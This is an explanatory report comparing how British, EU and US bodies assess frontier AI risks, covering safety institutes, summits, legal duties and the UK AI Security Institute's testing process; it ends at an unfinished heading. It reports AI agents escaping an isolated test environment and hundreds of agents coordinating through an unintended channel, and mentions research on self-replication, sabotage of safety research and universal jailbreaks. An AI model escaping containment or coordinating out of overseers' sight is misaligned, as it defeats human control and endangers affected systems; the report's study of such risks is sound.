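# How Governments Assess the Risks of Advanced AI in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States

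## What it means for a government to assess the risks of advanced AI

When governments assess advanced AI, public bodies find out what the most capable models can do, and judge what harm could follow and how likely it is. Until 2023, governments left this almost entirely to the companies that build the models. Since then, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States have each assigned the task to a public body, and about a dozen other countries have set up something similar. The powers of these bodies differ widely. Developers voluntarily give British and American testers access to models before release. EU law requires developers to assess their most capable models, and a regulator checks that they have done so.

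These models are general-purpose. A single one may write essays, write software, answer questions about virology and operate a computer. Governments call the most capable models at any given time "frontier AI". The term got its official meaning in November 2023, when 28 countries and the EU agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK Government published. The term covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems whose abilities could cause harm. The frontier moves as models improve, so a model that was on it in 2023 is now far behind, though it can still do any harm it could do then.

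### From capability to risk

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Testers may give the model exam questions, or see how far it can break into a simulated computer network. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability, so a low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A risk assessment is a judgement of both, and capability evaluations are one input to it.

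Finding software flaws illustrates the difference between what a model can do and the risk it poses. In the final of a competition for AI security tools held by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, one system working on its own found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs, plus some that nobody had planted. A government can't judge how worried to be from that result alone. For harm to follow, someone who wants to break in must have access to the model, and the model must help them. The target must run the flawed program, the attacker must have the further skills needed to turn the flaw into a working intrusion, and the target's defences must fail to stop it. A hospital with old software and no security staff has much to fear from such a model, while a bank that uses the same model to check its own code every night and fixes the flaws it finds may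 end up safer than before.

There is evidence for some of these links. Attackers do use AI. One developer reported in November 2025 that an intruder had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of a break-in. But Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops at December 2025, could not establish whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, because a rise in recorded attacks may also come from better detection. AI capabilities have advanced quickly since then. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that in 2026 the developer Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release. How much harm such a model would do still depends on the other links in the chain.

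Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. An assessor has reason to test a model both with safeguards, to learn what an ordinary user can get from it, and without them, to learn what somebody who has found a way round them can get. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, because their safeguards are easier to remove and the developer cannot recall the model once it is public.

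Governments care about pre-deployment access, in which a developer lets an outside body test a model before its release, because the developer can still repair the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, known as the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) had such access to OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to CEPA, it found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before the launch.

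Biological weapons are harder to assess than software flaws, because law and treaty forbid testing directly whether a model helps someone make one. Researchers use harmless stand-in tasks instead. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, but a good score on such problems does not show that a model could make a novice dangerous. Uplift studies address that question more directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Bengio and colleagues describe early uplift studies that found little or no effect, often with few participants and with models that soon went out of date. They also describe a more recent study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a weapon.

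Assessing risk includes deciding what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. In 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards. Its tests had produced no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, but it could not rule out that further testing would. Governments have to make the same sort of judgement, knowing less than the developer about how the model was built but more about who might want to misuse it.

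### The forms that assessment takes

Testing is the most visible form of assessment. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after their release. CAISSI, a centre within the US standards agency NIST, does related work with an emphasis on national security. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026. Testing lets a government learn about a model without relying on the developer's word, but it covers only the models that testers can access and the dangers they think to look for.

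Officials can also read what developers write about their own safety work. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer commits to specific measures once its models reach specific levels of ability. Some of these frameworks refer to safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Such documents have the drawback that companies are describing themselves, but officials can learn things from them that no test of a model would show, such as which threats a company considered and how it decides on a release.

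A reviewer with legal powers is in a better position here. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares AISI with the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Unlike AISI, the AI Office can investigate a developer for breaking the rules. But AISI had more experience when the paper was written in March 2025, having evaluated 16 models while the AI Office had evaluated none.

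Governments can also list AI in a national risk register, alongside pandemics and floods. In Bengio and colleagues' general definition, a risk register records each risk with its priority, its owner and the plan for dealing with it. Listing AI therefore makes a department answerable for the risk and lets ministers compare it with other risks that compete for the same money, but it adds no knowledge about any particular model.

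The scientific review is slower and broader than any of these. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 requested it, and it became the International AI Safety Report, now in its second edition. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. Britain's science department publishes it, and AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The 29 include China but not the United States, where developers produce most of the world's notable models. A seat on the panel doesn't commit a government to much, since members gave technical comments on drafts but the writers had the final say over the content. Neither the panel nor the report endorses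 any policy.

The 2026 edition is for policymakers who face what it calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. To help them, it narrows the scope of the first edition, which also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier, where the evidence is thinnest, and adds forecasts and a set of scenarios for 2030. It says the best systems improve from month to month, so when it was published in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, it was already becoming outdated as a record of what models can do. Its account of which kinds of evidence exist, and where the gaps lie, has dated less.

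### Bletchley, Seoul and the first institutes

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and both the United States and China attended. In the Bletchley Declaration, the participants recognised that the most capable models had the potential to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They said developers have a particularly strong responsibility for testing their own models, but they also agreed to build up "relevant public sector capability", and later government assessments built on this commitment. The declaration imposed no duties. The participants also said governments should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, so there was already a tension between assessing risks and pursuing economic ambitions.

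Britain launched its institute around the summit. Ministers told the UK Parliament that it was the first in the world and would let the public sector test models for safety and do its own research. The American institute dates from the same summit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, extended support for safety institutes beyond the first two. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as published by the Australian Government, participants pledged to support the creation or expansion of safety institutes and other bodies, "including supervisory bodies". Ten countries and the EU, but not China, went further in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They planned to share information about models, exchange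 tests, monitor incidents and form a network.

The network began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's evolving priorities. The British and American institutes had also dropped the word from their names earlier that year. The network mostly produces work on evaluation methods, including joint testing exercises and, in 2026, a first guide to good practice for outside evaluators.

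Comparable bodies in other countries vary widely. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), founded in February 2024, brings together 12 ministries and agencies and five technical organisations, and much of its output is guidance for business. South Korea's institute is established in statute. The AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026 (Jie, 2026), has one article on the institute and another on a duty to ensure AI safety (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Singapore and Canada each have an AI Safety Institute, and France has INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces recent papers on testing methods by all three. At the Seoul summit, Australia committed to creating an institute, which opened two years later, on 2 June 2026, according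 to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. It sits in the industry department, tests models, advises regulators and has memorandums of understanding with frontier developers. Thurnherr and colleagues note that India and China set up institutes around the time of the Paris summit of February 2025, and that neither country belongs to the network.

### Four views of how to do it

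There are four competing views on how governments should assess the risks of advanced AI. The British approach relies on a state research institute with enough expertise to be useful to AI companies, which voluntarily give it access to their models. The European view is that a developer that puts a powerful model on the market has a duty to the public to assess its risks, and that a regulator must be able to check the assessment. The American approach is also voluntary, but it concentrates on national security, where the government knows things that companies do not. The fourth view, which has strong support in the UK Parliament and some in the US Congress, is that assessment should be compulsory because a test that developers can decline offers little protection.

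Part of the disagreement is about facts. If tests measure the danger badly, a law requiring them achieves little, and a voluntary institute has less to offer. Nobody can be sure that companies will keep giving testers access to their models once an unwelcome result could stop a launch, or that governments will act on what they learn. People also disagree about who should do the assessing (state scientists, a regulator, private evaluators or the developers themselves under supervision) and who should see the results. Assessment costs money and can delay products, a serious concern for governments trying to attract the same companies they want to examine.

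## Why governments say they must assess AI risks, and the case against

Almost everyone agrees that developers should test their own models, but it is less obvious why a government should also test them or supervise the testing. Ministers, legislators and scholars have offered five main reasons. Some of these are reasons for the state in particular to assess the risks, while the rest show only that somebody should. Critics reply that the dangers are too uncertain to act on, or that officials are the wrong people to look for them.

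### Five arguments for a duty to assess

The oldest argument is that governments have a duty to protect the public. Pat McFadden, then a Cabinet Office minister, called keeping the public safe "the first duty of any Government" in his foreword to the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a 2025 study of long-term threats to the country. If advanced AI may endanger the public, the government has to find out how great the danger is, because it can't protect people from a danger it doesn't understand. This argument is hard to refute, because the danger only has to be serious enough to investigate. But the duty only obliges a government to make sure that somebody competent assesses the risk, and that might be the developer. Governments have the same duty over medicines, and there the drug companies run the trials while a regulator reviews the results.

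One reason not to leave risk assessment to developers is that AI can harm people outside their customer base. A hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted break-in, for example, may never have dealt with the developer. A company that bears only part of the harm it causes has reason to spend less on prevention than the public would want. Courts can correct this by making the company pay, but only up to what it owns, a limit that the economist Steven Shavell named the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion sells a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million because it can't lose more than it has. Spending $100 million to remove the risk would make no financial sense for the developer, although the public would gain ten times that sum. Compulsory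 insurance is another way to make developers take account of harm to outsiders, though an insurer would need some assessment of the risk before it could set a price.

Developers also know far more than the public about how their models behave, and an unfavourable report may prevent a launch, so the public has reason to discount a favourable one. In December 2025, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked two professors whether the public could trust big technology companies to regulate themselves, and both said no. In the committee's transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school gives two reasons. Companies want to grow and make money, and even well-meaning ones can't foresee what a general-purpose technology will do. Mollick said the people behind ChatGPT had no idea that it would disrupt education. There is little reason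 to think a government tester would have foreseen this either, so his second reason counts against officials too. The other witness, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, complained that companies typically publish a report on a model's problems and release the model anyway. If so, the problem is more the decision to release than the reporting, and an official assessment would change little unless somebody could act on it. An outside check is still worth having when a company is honest, because without one the public can't tell that its report is honest.

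The argument from secret knowledge applies to little beyond weapons, espionage and cyber attacks, but for those risks it is the best reason for the state to do the work itself. Whether a model's advice on nerve agents is dangerous depends on which steps are hard, how much is already public and who is trying. Governments classify much of this information, and a developer can't design a good test without it. They could share some of it with company staff who have security clearance, but are unlikely to share it all. On other risks, such as whether a model will deceive its operators, an intelligence agency has no special insight. Secret tests also produce results that outsiders can't check, and the agencies that run them have interests of their own. America's National Security Agency (NSA), for example, breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting networks from attack.

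Because of the evidence dilemma, governments also say that they need to learn more before they make rules. They argue that companies have no particular reason to produce the evidence legislators want, so the state should gather it. People who think the dangers are small can accept this argument as readily as people who think they are large, which is probably why ministers like it. Its drawback is that it includes no standard for when the evidence is sufficient. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond criticised the government for a "wait-and-see" approach, and the Labour peer Lord Watson of Invergowrie pointed out that ministers had committed to binding rules for the most powerful models almost two years earlier (Hansard, 2026).

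### Which arguments the official texts use

The British government justifies assessing AI risks by its duty to protect the public and the need for evidence. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) described incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. One agent used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel that nobody had meant them to have. Narayan argued that if AI capabilities advance faster than the means of controlling them, this "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security". The AI Security Institute exists partly so that the government can base policy on independent evidence about that risk. Secret knowledge also plays some part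 in the British case. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer from March, the minister told Parliament that the institute works with the national security community.

The incidents support only a fairly modest conclusion, because all of them arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately lowered, and Narayan thought that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented them. One occurred in the institute's own testing, so official assessment can also create a hazard. But some agents reached real systems, and every organisation affected had met its jurisdiction's cyber security standards. In those cases outsiders bore a risk from other people's tests, although Narayan did not make that argument.

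In the recitals of the AI Act, the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the law, the EU's legislators emphasise harm to outsiders and unequal knowledge. Recital 110 lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety among the risks of general-purpose models, and links the risks to a model's capabilities and reach. Most of the people hurt by such events would not have bought the model. Recital 101 concerns companies that build products on somebody else's model. They need to understand what it can do and depend on its developer to tell them, so the developer has a particular responsibility to document it. Neither recital relies on secret knowledge of threats, and national security remains the responsibility of the member states. This reasoning suits a law about products in a single market, and it leads to a duty that falls first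 on the developer.

Section 1 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, bases the case for government action almost entirely on national security. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents advanced AI as a source of national strength that also brings "new national security considerations". In the same section, Trump attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The section's argument does not rely on harm to bystanders or the incentives of developers. Section 3 adds a role for secret knowledge by providing for a classified test of models' cyber abilities and letting the director of the NSA decide which models cross the threshold. On its own, this reasoning justifies testing how well a model breaks into networks,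 but not examining many of the other harms in the EU's recitals.

### Older duties to assess national risks

Governments assessed national dangers long before they tested AI models. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment, gives the government's view of how likely the most serious risks are and what impact they would have. The duty to produce it is more political than legal, because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires local bodies such as councils and emergency services to assess the risk of emergencies but does not require ministers to publish a national register.

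AI fits awkwardly into this system because the register is mainly for sudden emergencies. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a pandemic and the loss of drinking water among the most significant. Ministers class AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that does harm itself and also makes emergencies more likely, and the UK Government analyses it with 25 other such risks in the Chronic Risks Analysis. The entry concentrates on frontier AI. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, job losses and lower barriers for cyber attackers, and mentions that frontier AI may help people design biological weapons. It gives no estimate of likelihood, because officials judged that the usual methods of scoring probability and impact work less well for slow, systemic risks. That choice is defensible, but it means that ministers can't use the entry to compare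 AI with a pandemic.

In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems escape human direction. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Dan Jarvis (2026) did not promise to include them but said that the science department's own AI risk register does. The new national register, published in July, added seven risks. They include cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, which the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) links to the rapid spread of AI. None of the additions that the Cabinet Office named involves loss of control.

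In the United States, Congress made assessment a legal duty in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which it passed as part of the annual defence bill. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the emergency agency FEMA to report on global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The report must include expert estimates of likelihood and consequences, and cover threats from emerging technologies as well as older ones such as nuclear war. The research institute RAND wrote the first assessment, published in October 2024, which covered AI as one of six hazards. RAND treated AI largely as something that could worsen other catastrophes, though it also discussed the possibility that humans lose power to AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) similarly argues that AI changes the speed,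 scale and interaction of existing risks and does not simply add a new one.

If that is right, a separate entry for AI will leave out much of the danger, and governments need to revise the entries on pandemics and power cuts whenever models improve. Yet the American law requires a new report only every ten years.

### The right to life

Human rights law might make the political duty to protect the public enforceable in court. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has long held that states must act to protect life as well as refrain from taking it. Its leading judgment on dangerous activities, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), concerned a methane explosion that killed 39 people at an Istanbul rubbish tip, two years after experts had warned the authorities about the gas. The Court found a breach of Article 2 and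 held that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), about the illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples, the Court held that uncertainty about the precise effects on a particular person's health did not release the state from its duty.

A lawyer could use these rulings to argue that governments must assess AI risks. States must guard against serious dangers to life that they know or ought to know about. Britain's testers have told ministers that advanced models could help people attack vital services or make weapons, so, on this argument, Britain must investigate and have some system of control. But both cases concerned a particular place and the people who lived near it, whereas the danger from an unreleased model is a forecast with no identifiable victims. The Court also gives states considerable choice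 in how they meet their duty, so a government could answer that a voluntary testing institute, together with criminal law and cyber security rules, is enough. Article 2 gives fair support to a duty to investigate the danger, but much weaker support to a duty to test every model before release.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, try to close this gap with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay may do irreversible harm. They argue that this is a general principle of international law, and that the right to life therefore obliges states to regulate AI's potential existential risk. Lawyers dispute whether the principle has that status, and the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to settle the question in a 1998 case about beef hormones. If it does not, the argument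 has to rely on the Court's case law.

During an inquiry by the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025, Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked witnesses to rate their concern about superintelligent AI as a threat to the right to life, from one to ten. Yampolskiy answered eleven. Mollick, who was more sceptical that anyone would build such a system, said four or five, but told members they should still listen to people who answered eleven. The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, and has no separate heading for the right to life. Its main examples are present harms to identifiable people, such as prisoners subjected to profiling that falls hardest on ethnic minorities. Yet the committee also wants to prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including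 through the capacity to escape human control, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote in an open letter in September 2026 that self-regulation by frontier companies was "nowhere near sufficient", as reported in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). His office has also called for supervisors with investigative powers in higher-risk settings, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. These recommendations are not legally binding on governments.

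### The case against

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of the sceptical view. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They argue that people and institutions remain the key actors and that it is wrong to treat AI as "a separate species", a phrase quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have too weak a basis to justify restricting the technology. They would prefer governments to strengthen society's general defences, which help against attacks from any source.

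Events have weakened part of this argument. Narayan told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were substantially ahead of the trend. These abilities are real, though nobody knows whether they will lead to a catastrophe. Slow adoption is also less reassuring when the users are criminals, who don't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator before they use a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a precise probability for an event without precedent would be largely guesswork. But they also want governments to fund research into AI risks and to monitor how people use AI and where it fails, so their case is far more an argument against heavy restrictions than against assessment.

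Other critics accept the risks but doubt officials' ability to assess them. Developers built the models, employ many of the leading researchers and can see how customers use their products. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, added in the Lords debate that developers have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously, and cited Anthropic's decision to refer its Mythos model to the AI Security Institute. Lord Watson drew the opposite lesson from Mythos, arguing that Anthropic had held the model back from the public but a developer more blindly driven by profit might not. Some evidence suggests that outsiders find problems that insiders miss. According to Hansard, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra told peers that the institute had tested over 30 models, and that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings.

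Official tests may also give false assurance. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, so much of the danger depends on circumstances that no test of the model can reveal. Customers who treat a government test as a certificate may drop their own precautions. Britain's institute has said from the start that it does not declare models safe, though ministers or newspapers may still describe the models it tests that way. Context also matters less for some abilities, since instructions for making a virus spread more easily, for example, are dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

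Lord Young also worried that more red tape would favour established companies, which can afford compliance departments, over "scrappy upstarts". That is plausible for rules that cover every business that uses AI, and Rijo reports that the human rights committee itself wants lighter requirements for low-risk systems. The argument is less persuasive for tests of frontier models, because their developers have already spent very large sums on training and a state institute does much of the testing. It is harder to judge when a small company releases an open-weight model close to the frontier.

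The last objection is that ordinary law can act once harm has occurred. Police can prosecute hackers, victims can sue, and regulators can deal with AI in the fields they know. Baroness Lloyd defended the government's preference for regulating most AI at the point of use by arguing that sector regulators understand the risks and the companies they oversee. Mollick told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that nobody can anticipate all the bad effects of such a technology, that trying to may even amplify them, and that a fast response is better. Acting after the harm works when people can notice, trace and undo it. But the committee found that people are often unaware that AI has affected them, and that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and nobody can recall an open-weight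 model or an engineered virus. Governments that rely on a fast response also still need to look ahead. Mollick's first recommendation to the committee was a policy-making, regulatory or advisory body that stays close to the frontier, because governments need early signals of where the models are going.

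## How Britain assesses AI risk through a state institute with voluntary access

The reasoning behind Britain's AI Security Institute is that government knows too little about frontier models, because most of the people who understand them work for the companies that build them. The state should therefore start by hiring some of those people. The reasoning also assumes that companies will let them test unreleased models, because skilled testers find weaknesses that the companies want to fix. Legislation can wait until ministers know what it should require, and ministers may never need it if companies cooperate well enough.

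In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), used the Industrial Revolution to argue that protecting people from a new technology takes institutions with deep expertise as well as laws. Narayan recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but that they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. A factory inspectorate followed in 1833, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. This precedent is a good argument against passing an AI law that nobody in government is competent to apply, but a worse one for relying on cooperation, because the Factory Act of 1833 gave the inspectors the right to enter mills and penalise owners who broke the rules.

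Labour promised something closer to the 1833 model before it took office. Its 2024 manifesto committed the party to "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, as quoted by the blogger oliritchie in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. No such law existed by the end of November 2026. In the October speech, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. This lets ministers decide whether and when to legislate.

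### Mandate, money and people

The UK AI Security Institute researches the risks of advanced AI, and possible remedies, so that governments can keep the public safe. Besides hacking and weapons, its staff study whether models behave as intended, whether people could control one that didn't, and whether a model could copy itself or do AI research unaided. Others study how AI influences people's opinions and how society can become more resilient as AI spreads.

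In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power, in the national AI Research Resource and the programme to build an exascale supercomputer. The institute needs computing power more for its own experiments and for work on open-weight models than for testing closed models, which normally run on their developers' machines. More than £15 million was available for grants to outside researchers. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as intended. By February 2026 the Alignment Project had £27 million, including money from partners, and had chosen its first 60 projects.

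The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that the government set up earlier in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became the institute's chair. It took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and by then it had begun testing models before their release. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Several of its leaders come from the industry. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They know how developers work, and developers take them seriously, but they may also share the developers' assumptions about which risks matter.

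Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell direct the institute. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director before them.

It has become less clear where the AI Security Institute sits in government. Ministers set it up inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and in the autumn of 2026 its website still described it as a directorate of that department. But by October the government had reorganised its departments. The Cabinet Office published Narayan's speech jointly with a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and Narayan, who now attends cabinet, had made his September statement to Parliament from the Cabinet Office. Most likely, the website is out of date and the institute takes much of its political direction from the centre of government. Which department is in charge matters somewhat, because one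 that promotes business and trade has its own reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) linked the decision to the government's plans for economic growth, arguing that Britain could not become a centre of AI innovation unless it reduced the risks. National security would remain a driving principle, alongside protecting citizens from crime. The government said at the time that the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI.

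The institute continued to study the risk of losing control of AI systems after its name changed, although some people took the new name to mean that it would look only at terrorists and hackers. In a letter about the change, Kyle cited the first International AI Safety Report for the possibility that risks would come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. In spring 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could replicate itself without human help, and in April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

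Research on society has also survived, including a study of political persuasion by chatbots published in *Science* in December 2025. The change was clearest in the work on crime, which grew to include fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It was a loss for people whose main worry is unfair treatment by automated systems, because no other British body has comparable technical staff to investigate it.

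### One assessment, from agreement to publication

Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed ministers in the spring of 2026, is a useful case to follow, although other cases show some stages more clearly.

The AI Security Institute's assessments start with an agreement between the institute and the developer. British and American testers jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and in September 2025 the institute described its continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. Google DeepMind expanded its arrangement that December with a memorandum of understanding on research, and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with the institute on high-risk capabilities and safeguards. A memorandum of understanding records what the two sides intend to do and normally has no legal force, so either can withdraw.

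The developer decides what to hand over and when, as Anthropic did when it referred Mythos to the institute. Testers sometimes receive an early version, as they did in 2025 with a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, so their findings may not hold exactly for the released model. Companies also give the institute some information about how they develop their models, which helps testers work out why a model behaved as it did.

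The testers published results on how well Mythos Preview could carry out cyber attacks. They used "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text, and simulated attacks that require many steps in the right order. The model improved on earlier models in the challenges, continuing the trend, and did significantly better in the long simulations. For other models, separate teams have tried to break the safeguards or to catch the model acting against its instructions.

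The institute tells developers about weaknesses privately before the public hears of them. This follows a custom in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the maker and gives it time to make repairs before publishing. In September 2025 the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps defend the country against cyber attacks, explored how far that custom could work for AI safeguards. One difficulty is that a developer can patch a faulty program, but a trick that gets round one model's safeguards may also work on other companies' models. In February 2026, for example, the institute described an automated method for producing "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, even on the best-defended systems. The institute probably does most good at the private stage, as with the weaknesses that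 OpenAI fixed in GPT-5 before launch. This is also the stage that outsiders can see least of, since they usually learn that a company made changes but not which of the institute's suggestions it turned down.

Publication is the last stage. On 16 April 2026, techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Mythos was substantially better at offensive hacking than any model it had tested before. The institute usually publishes findings on single models in short posts, as it did for Mythos. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, covers longer trends by pooling two years of results across many models.

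### How findings reach ministers and the NCSC

Ministers warned of the danger from Mythos-class models almost at once. On 15 April 2026 Liz Kendall, then science secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models were becoming able to do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. In a separate letter to the *Financial Times*, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, urged organisations to raise their basic standards of security. Testers, ministers and the NCSC thus gave businesses much the same message in the same week, as one would hope with an institute inside government.

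Much of this coordination depends on individuals. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, so she could take the institute's findings directly to the Prime Minister. She gave up both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. The government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser in due course. Such an arrangement works well while it lasts, but the next adviser may not know the institute's work from the inside.

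The link with the NCSC is more settled. The two bodies have published joint work on how defenders can use advanced models, and the NCSC has advised the institute on securing its test systems since the incident there in the summer. In his September statement, Narayan also gave the institute a part in writing security rules. It will supply evidence and technical expertise as ministers consider whether to strengthen protections for autonomous AI systems through NCSC guidance, a forthcoming statutory code of practice or the Cyber Assessment Framework, which organisations use to check their cyber defences. Voluntary testing could therefore shape binding duties, though these would mostly fall on organisations that use AI, not on the companies that develop it.

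The same statement announced £115 million for two new programmes, funded through the government's Defence Investment Plan. One is on AI biosecurity. The other will build a government capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Narayan did not say how the programmes would divide the money or what part the institute would play. The second programme fills a gap, because testing before release cannot stop an agent that is already out of control in someone's network. Narayan spoke of investing in the capacity to understand AI, to control it and "to recover when something goes wrong". Until then, Britain had put most of its effort into understanding AI.

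On the day of the October speech, the institute published guidance on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, a step from testing models towards advising companies on how to build them. According to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026), the guidance includes ways to close gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models. Narayan wanted the institute to have a significant role in shaping shared technical standards, which developers have no legal duty to follow.

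### The letter of 29 November

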